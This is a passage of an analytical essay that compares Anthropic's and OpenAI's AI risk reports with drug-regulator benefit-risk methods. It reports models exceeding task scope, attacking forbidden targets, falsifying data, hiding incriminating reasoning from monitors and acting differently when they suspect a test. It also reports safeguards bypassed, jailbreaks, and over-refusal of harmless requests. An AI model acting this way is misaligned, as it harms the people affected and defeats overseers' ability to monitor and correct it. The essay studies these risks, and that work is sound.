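Each report covers all the models that Anthropic offers to the public on a given date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. The policy sets out the contents in roughly this order:

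1. **Threat models.** A threat model is a specific way in which an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic explains how it chose them and covers at least the four in the policy.
2. **Evidence.** For each model, Anthropic reports tests of its abilities and behaviour, including tests by outsiders where appropriate.
3. **Mitigations.** Anthropic describes its security, its filters and its work on the model's behaviour, and discusses how well they work.
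4. **Risk from each threat.** Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after these precautions and discusses whether it has crossed a threshold.
5. **Overall risk.** Anthropic combines the separate assessments into one.
6. **Risk-benefit determination.** Anthropic explains whether, and if so why, it believes that the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic must also describe its plans for monitoring the risks and disclose where its precautions have changed or lapsed since the previous report. Drug companies have a similar duty to report safety problems after approval.

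The sabotage section of Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how the early steps fit together. It considers the threat that a model with wide access inside a company could tamper with the company's systems or decisions, for instance by distorting safety research. Testers found no consistent dangerous goals in Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Anthropic judged the model's ability to deceive too weak to invalidate those tests. The mitigations were internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's behaviour. Anthropic then assessed eight ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

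The policy gives much less guidance for the last step. It does not specify which benefits count, how to measure them, or how much benefit would justify a given risk. FDA's framework doesn't quantify that tradeoff either, but its reviewers have trial results that measure the benefit and a legal standard for whether those results are good enough.

### When the argument depends on other companies

Anthropic must do more if it wants to defend its risks by comparing them with those of other developers, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what would happen without it, given what is already available.

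The extra duties apply when Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its current models or building more capable ones, including benefits to its mission and to safety research, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

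Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and decide what to do based on it, then send it to the board and the trust for information. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The policy contains no test for what counts as major.

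Drug regulators don't need a rule like this. A company cannot defend a dangerous pill by arguing that a competitor would otherwise sell a worse one, because the regulator can refuse the competitor as well. Anthropic has no assurance that anyone would stop its competitors in the same way. It has rated all its risks low or very low so far, so the extra duties have apparently not applied.

### The February report

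Anthropic's full determination in February was two sentences long. Anthropic stated that the risk from each threat was low, with a caveat about speeding up AI development elsewhere. It judged that its continued work still passed the test because the work let it do various things that might benefit society.

The benefit Anthropic weighed was its own position as a leading AI company, which it said lets it do good in three ways. It can put extra effort into valuable uses of AI in areas such as life sciences, education and healthcare. It can develop safety practices and make them cheap enough for competitors to copy and lawmakers to require. And it can tell governments and the public what advanced AI can do, with the credibility of a company that builds it.

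Few of these benefits come with numbers. Anthropic offered nonprofits discounts of 70 to 75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for research and scientific literature in the previous 28 days. These figures measure price and use, a bit like prescription counts for a drug. They don't measure how much faster the scientists worked or what they discovered.

Anthropic said it was counting only its "differential impacts", meaning those beyond the impacts of the industry as a whole. This is sensible, since many users could turn to another company's model if Claude did not exist. But it makes the figure of 10,000 scientists hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of them would have done the same work with another tool.

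The same comparator also complicates the risk side. If Anthropic's main benefit comes from being at the frontier, the main harm may be that it pushes the frontier forward. Anthropic acknowledges that competitors can learn from its models, train their own systems on Claude's answers, or attract more investment because Claude has shown that AI is profitable. Faster progress might leave less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic does not know whether the overall effect is good or bad, so it could only mention the effect as a caveat.

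Anthropic expected the benefits section to become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. Even a vague benefit can outweigh low risks, but if the risks become high, the determination will depend on benefits that Anthropic has hardly begun to measure.

### The August report

The second report came out on 14 August 2026, ran to 186 pages and covered models up to 15 July. Between the first and second reports, Anthropic published a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release generally, and judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

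The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) discusses most of the August ratings in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The table compares them with the February ratings.

| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
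| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The blog summary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) counts only two increases and describes automated research as staying at "low", although Anthropic's February summary rated it "very low".

Two of the changes followed discoveries about Anthropic's own safeguards. Anthropic attributes the higher misalignment rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, Claude had unintended internet access 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after a similar incident at OpenAI.

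The higher rating for known weapons followed Anthropic's discovery that some traffic had for eleven months bypassed its classifiers, the automatic filters that block help with biological weapons. The traffic came from contractors who rate the model's answers, and the system had treated it as internal use. The gap covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic worried most that there might be similar gaps it had not found. The most informative evidence came from use, just as regulators learned about the brain infection linked to natalizumab from reports after approval. But nobody outside Anthropic could count these cases.

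The August report also contains a more formal argument about misalignment, which a post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), explains step by step. Anthropic first splits off risks that fall outside its eight ways for sabotage to happen, and misalignment that somebody plants deliberately, and argues that both are low. It divides the rest into three kinds. For each kind, the expected harm is P × H × U, where P is the probability that the misalignment occurs, H is the harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic fills in the terms with words:

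| Kind of misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low for P and H combined | Low for P and H combined | Low |

This has the same structure as the natalizumab calculation, which multiplied each rate by a weight, but the ratings here are words, which cannot be multiplied. Whether "high" times "low" times "low" makes a low risk depends on the numbers those words stand for. Known misalignment is common, so its total risk depends heavily on how small "low" is in the other two columns.

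Much of the argument also relies on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without leaving evidence. If so, the absence of evidence for severe misalignment is reassuring, but Anthropic acknowledges that several of its other claims fail if this one is wrong. Mowshowitz accepts the claim for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice everything, given how long the internet access went undetected. He says Anthropic's claims pointed to a "very low" risk, and it chose "low" because of its uncertainty. EMA's assessors also judge the balance of benefits and risks first and then adjust for uncertainty.

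Anthropic did give numerical estimates for new biological weapons. It put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19 at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5 to 20% per decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which spans a factor of 400 and matches the per-group figures if there are ten such groups.

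Mowshowitz thinks even the high end of the range is too low and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. A benefit-risk assessment would most need to know how much danger Claude adds, but the range describes the danger from these groups in general. Anthropic did give a dollar estimate for such events, noting that a 1% yearly chance of another COVID-19 could imply expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the benefits that Mowshowitz lists from the report has a dollar value.

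Those benefits include holding back Mythos Preview, refusing certain military and surveillance uses, supporting state AI laws, strong safeguards, alignment research, publishing information about risks, and help for especially beneficial uses. Drug reviewers would put several of these under risk management, because they limit harm from Anthropic's own products. Anthropic may also be counting them twice. A good filter lowers the risk rating and is then counted again among the benefits that outweigh the remaining risk. AstraZeneca's team warned against this kind of double counting in drug assessments.

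In August, Anthropic again concluded that the work passes the test. Webull reports that Anthropic acknowledged the balance could shift as its systems become more capable.

### The reports against FDA's grid

FDA's grid helps show which parts of an assessment the Risk Reports already contain. The February report fits the grid as follows.

| Part of FDA's grid | What Anthropic's February report offers |
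|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | No account of which problems Claude's users have or how serious they are |
| Current treatment options | Comparison with other developers on risk, but none on how useful their models are |
| Benefit | What Anthropic can do as a leading company, mostly without figures |
| Risk and risk management | Four threats, with tests, safeguards, gaps and a rating for each |
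| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | Two sentences, which refer back to the low risks and the list of activities |

The risk row is well covered. The sections on the four threats take up about 74 pages and keep evidence fairly separate from judgment, as FDA's two columns do. The benefits get about four pages. Length alone proves little, since EMA's report on vandetanib also had only about three pages on the benefit-risk balance, but the rest of that report included trial results on what the drug did for patients.

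The first two rows are nearly empty because Anthropic has no indication to work from. FDA can ask how bad leukaemia is and what patients can already take for it. Claude's users include programmers, scientists and schools, and each group has different needs and alternatives. Anthropic already counts the users, and it could fill in the rows for one group at a time. For genomics researchers, for example, it could describe which analyses slow them down, what other tools they have, and how much time Claude saves.

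The determinations also leave out some serious harms. Anthropic chooses which threats to assess by their likelihood, the damage they could do, how much AI adds to the danger, and how they compare with past events. In August it left cyberattacks out of the main threats. Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves. The omission gives them a weight of zero, as it did for the outcomes missing from natalizumab's value tree. The incidents in cybersecurity tests affected the overall assessment only because Anthropic treated them as evidence about misalignment.

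FDA assesses one drug for one use before the company can sell it, while Anthropic assesses all its models together every few months. Claude Opus 5 came out after the August report's cut-off date, so the determination did not cover it. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis, but that analysis only has to cover the risks. Under the policy, Anthropic can therefore release a model without any document that weighs that model's benefits against its risks.

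Covering everything at once does have an advantage, because some of the risks come from models that Anthropic does not sell. The August report described an unreleased system called Model 2, which staff use heavily for coding and other tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model. A review that began only when a company wanted to sell a model would miss Model 2.

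### Applicant and judge

FDA reviewers rerun a company's analyses and can refuse to approve the drug. For a Risk Report, Anthropic's staff run most of the tests and draft the text, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision. The checks on this process are real, but all of them are internal. The two decision-makers get comments from colleagues, at least 200 employees see the full version, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

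Outside review began before the rewrite. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published a pilot report on misalignment, in which they found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk. They published it with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In early 2026, METR also reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

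METR then reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. This objection concerns the evidence, so METR could be right even if the risk was in fact very low. A finding like this could delay an approval at FDA, but it is advisory under Anthropic's policy.

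The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders cannot judge its conclusions for themselves. Reviewers would get a nearly complete copy, and Anthropic would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days. They could have no financial interest in the company and would need the trust's approval.

When the requirement can apply therefore depends on how Anthropic defines "highly capable", and it has changed that definition twice since February. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic says it wants to catch the point at which progress starts to feed on itself, and that this has been hard to define. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon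 filters off* reports that in August the company described its research as significantly faster thanks to Claude but not yet twice as fast. The article also reports that Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register improvements.

The trust can request a review even when the policy does not require one. It had not done so for the August report, and Mowshowitz recommends that it do so next time.

### The case against version 3, and the reply

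The main criticism of the rewrite is that Anthropic dropped a promise people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that some had made important decisions based on it, and he describes flexibility as the new version's basic design principle. A company that has promised to weigh risks against benefits can reach whatever conclusion it likes, particularly if it also decides what the benefits are, whereas one that has promised to stop at a certain point has to explain itself if it carries on.

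The changes to the thresholds make this criticism stronger. The threshold for new biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. As The Next Web notes, Anthropic says its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. The old wording may have been a poor guide to the real danger, but drug companies cannot rewrite the standard while their own product is under review. Mowshowitz expects AI developers to change any threshold that a model crosses in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model is obviously risky without crossing one. He thinks Anthropic's release decisions have been good so far, but still wants it to keep to thresholds that later look mistaken, because companies in a hurry to release a product will find reasons to make exceptions.

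Anthropic replies that it can commit to its own plans and publish its progress, but that stopping alone might make the world less safe. It would rather say in advance that a promise depends on competitors than break an unconditional one later. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reports a further justification, that the old policy created perverse incentives around reaching higher thresholds. A company that faces burdensome obligations once it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to find it.

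## GPT-6 Astra and its successors: an effects table for a release decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two days after concluding that the model could break into well-protected computer systems without human guidance. It justified the release by the strength of its safeguards. Its launch documents contain no risk-benefit determination of the kind Anthropic writes, but they do include dozens of test results comparing Astra with OpenAI's previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol. An effects table needs paired figures like these, so Astra is a good case for trying to fill one in.

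### From a warning to a release

OpenAI makes such decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks that it first published in December 2023. The framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up the development of AI. Each has capability thresholds called High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

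On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions. In July, OpenAI agents running a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

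On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that some of the evidence came from tests on real, widely used software. The company's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a web browser, though the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. However, Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully protected target.

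OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* explains that the launch version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for security flaws, but would not write exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. OpenAI reserved the strongest functions for a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, a tier for security professionals whose identity it has checked.

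Several layers of safeguards restricted everyone else's access to those functions. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, and to refuse more of them from accounts that looked risky. Filters scanned conversations and blocked dangerous answers. A separate monitor checked the model's reasoning and actions and could pause a task if Astra seemed to be exceeding its instructions.

### A rule about safeguards

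OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it went ahead because Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It considered severe harm both from people misusing Astra and from Astra doing damage that nobody had asked for. For misuse, OpenAI tested the safeguards against three kinds of catastrophe: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

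OpenAI did not consider benefits when it applied this rule, and most developers' threshold policies also leave them out. An advantage is that a company cannot justify a dangerous release by imagining large benefits, which is the usual worry about Anthropic's approach.

However, the word "sufficiently" implies that some risk remains and that OpenAI accepts it. Drug regulators decide how much risk is acceptable by looking at what patients stand to gain. OpenAI's documents give no limit for the remaining risk, either as a probability or as an amount of damage, so readers can't tell what would have been insufficient.

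Benefits did influence the decision, but outside the rule. If OpenAI had cared only about minimising severe harm, it would have had no reason to let anyone use Astra's strongest hacking functions. It planned to give them to defenders so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters the same functions could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards. OpenAI also acknowledged that the launch version would hinder legitimate work more than the company ultimately wanted. OpenAI must have weighed these benefits and harms against each other, but it hasn't explained how in its published reasons.

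### What belongs in the tree

A drug assessor would start with the comparator. GPT-5.6 Sol is the obvious choice, because OpenAI's customers already had it and OpenAI ran most of its tests on both models. Comparing Astra with Sol shows what changed when Astra arrived, but not whether releasing Astra was safer than releasing nothing or releasing it only to vetted defenders. The comparison also leaves out competitors' models, which some users would otherwise have chosen.

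The value tree could look like this:

- Benefits
  - Useful work: science, software, business, health
  - Defence: security flaws that defenders find and repair
- Harms
  - Misuse: cyberattacks, and biological or chemical weapons
  - Unauthorised action: attacks or other damage that no user asked for
  - Weaker oversight: misbehaviour that monitors miss
  - Blocked work: legitimate tasks that the safeguards refuse or interrupt

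Blocked work could instead go under benefits, as a reduction in useful work, but it should appear only once. Weaker oversight is, strictly speaking, a cause of harm rather than a harm itself, and it would not need its own branch if anyone could count the harms it leads to.

Hacking ability is harder to classify as a benefit or a risk. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the score as an achievement, while the system card lists it as evidence of danger and warns that Astra may have seen some of the flaws in training. Both uses are reasonable, since the same skill helps defenders and attackers. A proper effects table would avoid the problem by counting the skill's effects, such as flaws repaired and systems broken into, but nobody had those counts at launch.

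### The effects table

Most of the figures below come from the system card. The two figures for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, come from The Next Web's September 2026 article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The last column shows who ran the test and whether the result is only a surrogate for the outcome that matters.

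| Effect | What the figure measures | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Favourable** | | | | |
| Useful work in science, software and business | Gain to users | no figure | no figure | Empty |
| Help with clinicians' questions | HealthBench Professional score, adjusted for length of answer | 60.5 | 64.7 | OpenAI; surrogate |
| Help for vetted defenders | Tasks completed in which the user needs proof that a flaw is exploitable | 90% | 92% | OpenAI; surrogate |
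| Flaws repaired before attackers use them | Number repaired | no figure | no figure | Empty |
| **Unfavourable** | | | | |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | Harmful cyber requests refused (higher is better) | 59.0% (53.9 to 64.1) | 91.5% (88.4 to 94.4) | OpenAI; surrogate |
| Hacking ability if safeguards fail | Irregular's challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Outside lab; surrogate |
| Attacks outside the assigned task | Attempts in OpenAI's test | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI; surrogate |
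| Attacks outside the assigned task | Attacks completed in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% | Government body; surrogate |
| Serious misbehaviour in coding work | Flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | OpenAI; surrogate |
| Weaker oversight | Tests in which the model could control its own written reasoning | 48% | 93% | Government body; surrogate |
| Security work blocked | Proof tasks completed with ordinary access (higher is better) | 5% | 2.4% | OpenAI; fairly direct |
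| Biology work blocked | Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4.7% | Outside nonprofit; fairly direct |
| Legitimate tasks stopped in everyday use | Share stopped | no figure | no figure | Empty |
| Severe cyberattack | Probability | no figure | no figure | Empty |

Four of the fourteen rows are empty, and they are the ones a decision-maker would most want to fill. Eight of the other ten contain surrogate measures. Cancer regulators also work with surrogates, but they usually have some evidence from earlier drugs about how well tumour shrinkage predicts survival. Nobody has shown how well a refusal rate predicts the number of attacks.

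### Refusals and what they are worth

In OpenAI's test, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. At these rates, Astra would comply with 85 of every 1,000 such requests and Sol with 410. Taken at face value, this is a larger improvement than most new drugs offer over old ones.

The comparison favours Astra, though, because the requests were jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get round a model's refusals, that OpenAI had generated by attacking its earlier models. OpenAI says it therefore expected those models to do badly. This is like comparing a new antibiotic with an old one on bacteria that had already survived the old one. To check that Astra had learned more than the particular attacks in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker program that it had kept out of that training. That helps show whether Astra is robust, but it doesn't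 make the comparison with Sol fair.

Astra is also better at hacking, so each failure could do more damage. Sol complies 4.8 times as often, so if attackers make the same number of attempts on both models, Astra does less harm overall only if a successful jailbreak of Astra is less than 4.8 times as damaging as one of Sol. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges, which is well below 4.8, but damage does not rise in step with the number of challenges solved. A model that can just manage to break into a bank's systems is far more dangerous than one that just fails to. A more capable model would probably also attract more attackers.

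The test left out the filters and monitors that surround Astra in ordinary use, so the 8.5% failure rate overstates what an attacker would get from the released product. The tests on the complete system had no comparator. Four private companies tried to break it and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has added protections against them. OpenAI thinks some jailbreak will probably always exist for a model of this type, and it aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

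For biology, the outside nonprofit SecureBio tested the safeguarded versions of both models. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, against 66.2% for Sol, and 4.7% of harmless requests, against 1%. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends partly on how common harmful requests are. If one biology request in a thousand were harmful, then in a million requests Astra would refuse about 167 more harmful ones than Sol and about 37,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 220 extra harmless refusals for each extra harmful one. That rate is only an illustration, and the test questions may not resemble real ones. Even 220 harmless refusals could be justified if a harmful request might lead to a weapon, but might not be if the person asking would probably have failed anyway.

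### Two opposite results on staying within bounds

The largest disagreement in the table concerns whether Astra attacks systems outside its task. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in the hacking exercise its agents had been running at the time, and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol went after the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, or 56% according to *Path to Astra*, and Astra never did. When OpenAI reran a slightly updated version later in September, Sol's figure was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero.

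AISI's own scenario simulated a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI counted supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. According to The Next Web, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. Every system was simulated, so nobody came to harm, and AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI's system card, which summarises AISI's findings, reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 12% and 29.2% probably reflect different settings or ways of counting.

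A drug assessor who saw two trials with opposite results would first ask how they differed. OpenAI's forbidden targets were part of the exercise itself, whereas AISI's were on a simulated internet outside it. OpenAI also trains its models not to cheat or act without authorisation, although it says it did not train Astra on situations designed to match this test. AISI's result has the advantage of coming from an organisation that did not make the model. The fall from 12% to 0.4% matters in practice because it means Astra's behaviour depends heavily on how clearly users state the limits. Drug regulators face the same problem when a medicine is safe only if patients follow the leaflet.

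Both results are hard to interpret because Astra may have suspected a test. AISI found that Astra often raised the possibility of a simulation in its written reasoning, sometimes correctly. The 29.2% would be less worrying if Astra attacked only because it knew that the targets were fake, and the zero would be less reassuring if it left OpenAI's targets alone because it suspected a trap. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had the same problem. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo, which had three days for its testing, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way.

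OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work may be the most useful of its own tests, because it looks most like a trial. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had both models continue each conversation from just before its last step. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. The simulated sessions were realistic enough that a model asked to pick out the real one chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

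But OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' written reasoning, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could therefore come from Astra writing down less evidence of misbehaviour. The misbehaviour and oversight rows are not independent, so it would be a mistake to treat the improvement in one as offsetting the decline in the other.

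OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor, but says it remains confident in the release because Astra respects restrictions better than Sol. This is the closest the system card comes to the right-hand column of FDA's grid, where reviewers give their reasons. OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't say what the limit is.

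### Blocked work and the missing benefits

For security professionals, access matters much more than the choice of model. OpenAI tested both models on tasks where defenders need proof that a flaw can be exploited, so that they know which flaws to repair first. With ordinary access, Sol completed 5% of these tasks and Astra, though far more capable, completed 2.4%. With Daybreak Blue, Sol completed 90% and Astra 92%, and both models completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

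Limiting access to defenders is a bit like EMA's restriction of vandetanib to the patients who gain enough from it. But EMA could describe those patients by symptoms that a doctor could check. OpenAI has to identify defenders from identity checks and patterns of use, and people can lie about their intentions. Its threat model also includes attackers who take over trusted accounts.

OpenAI warned that its safeguards might also interrupt work unrelated to security, particularly long tasks. It did not estimate how often this would happen, and could hardly have known before release.

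The favourable half of the table has little in it, although OpenAI published many scores, including 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. These scores are surrogates for usefulness, and the second depends on how the test is run. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, also reports a score of 62.7% in the standard set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare models. The gap of about 37 points is larger than Astra's lead over Sol in refusing harmful cyber requests.

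On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores, including the modest gain on clinicians' questions, because it had misconfigured the test. At launch, nobody had measured whether Astra saved doctors time or improved treatment. Economic benefits have been measured for some other models, but an assessor of Astra would have had to rely on benchmark scores.

### Who follows up the doubts

OpenAI's system card also contains enough to fill in a version of the last column of EMA's table, on the follow-up to each doubt.

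| Doubt | Planned response |
|---|---|
| Astra may not respect limits outside OpenAI's tests | Monitoring of Astra's actions in customers' use, with power to pause tasks |
| Astra may behave differently when it suspects a test | Further experiments by AISI |
| Written reasoning is becoming less informative | Research into the causes and into other ways of monitoring |
| Safeguards may block too much security work | More precise safeguards and wider access through Daybreak |
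| Tests may misjudge Astra's biological abilities | Possible laboratory studies; stronger tests |
| Size of the benefits | None in the system card |

Most of these responses resemble those in EMA's table for vandetanib, but EMA can make a further trial a condition of approval, whereas OpenAI set its own conditions and can change them. OpenAI has at least kept its system card up to date. In the four weeks after launch, it corrected scores, reran several alignment tests, and added a warning that an absence of failures in its tests does not prove Astra is reliable.

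### GPT-6.1 Astra held back, GPT-6.2 Astra released

Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI's process can end in a refusal, and on the same branch of the value tree where GPT-6 Astra's results conflicted. OpenAI did release GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model of that generation, so it seems to have judged the two separately. The refusal could also have shown how much risk OpenAI tolerates. Nixon and colleagues used natalizumab's withdrawal to work out how bad regulators must have thought one brain infection was. Similarly, a reader who knew how often GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped in OpenAI's tests could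 place OpenAI's limit between the two rates, but that isn't possible without the figures for the rejected model. FDA leaves a similar gap, because it publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves but generally not of those it rejects.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, along with GPT-6.2 Sol, an efficient model for everyday work. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, Rojas (2026) reports that both were available that day to several groups of paying ChatGPT customers and to developers. The first Astra had gone to a limited set of organisations before anyone else.

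The ratings had also gone up. Both new models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). GPT-6 Sol, released in September, was only High in cybersecurity. Within eleven weeks, the rating that had led OpenAI to delay its flagship applied to a model it sells for everyday use at a quarter of the flagship's price. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra did not reach. InfoCity reports that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

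EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new cyber safeguards may constrain some vulnerability research and security testing. A full effects table for GPT-6.2 Astra would compare these restrictions with those of GPT-6 Astra, which already blocked most such work for ordinary users.

As evidence of benefit, OpenAI again offered test scores, this time with prices. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its September predecessor by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much. These figures are OpenAI's own, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The company also claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, and noted that Anthropic's result left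 out nine tasks. A lower price benefits customers and is easier to verify than a score, but it also makes the model cheaper for attackers.

OpenAI compared its model with a competitor's here to show how useful it was. For the risks in GPT-6 Astra's system card, it mostly compared the model with its own earlier models. Each comparison makes sense by itself, but a benefit-risk assessment needs the same comparator for benefits and risks. If the alternative to GPT-6.2 Astra is Claude Fable 5.2, the table should show how often Claude Fable 5.2 attacks systems outside its task.

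Independent rankings were less favorable than OpenAI's. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on one broad index of AI ability and trailed it by three points on another. Within days of the launch, he called early user comments "unpromising" but thought it was too soon to judge. Comments from users who choose to post them are weak evidence, but they describe actual use, unlike most of what OpenAI published.

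### What a reader can reconstruct

OpenAI published enough for a careful reader to follow much of the decision on GPT-6 Astra. It released the definition of the Critical threshold, the evidence that Astra met it, the comparisons with Sol, the kinds of safeguard and a frank account of several weaknesses. It included AISI's unwelcome result in the system card. It also disclosed that an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and that the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

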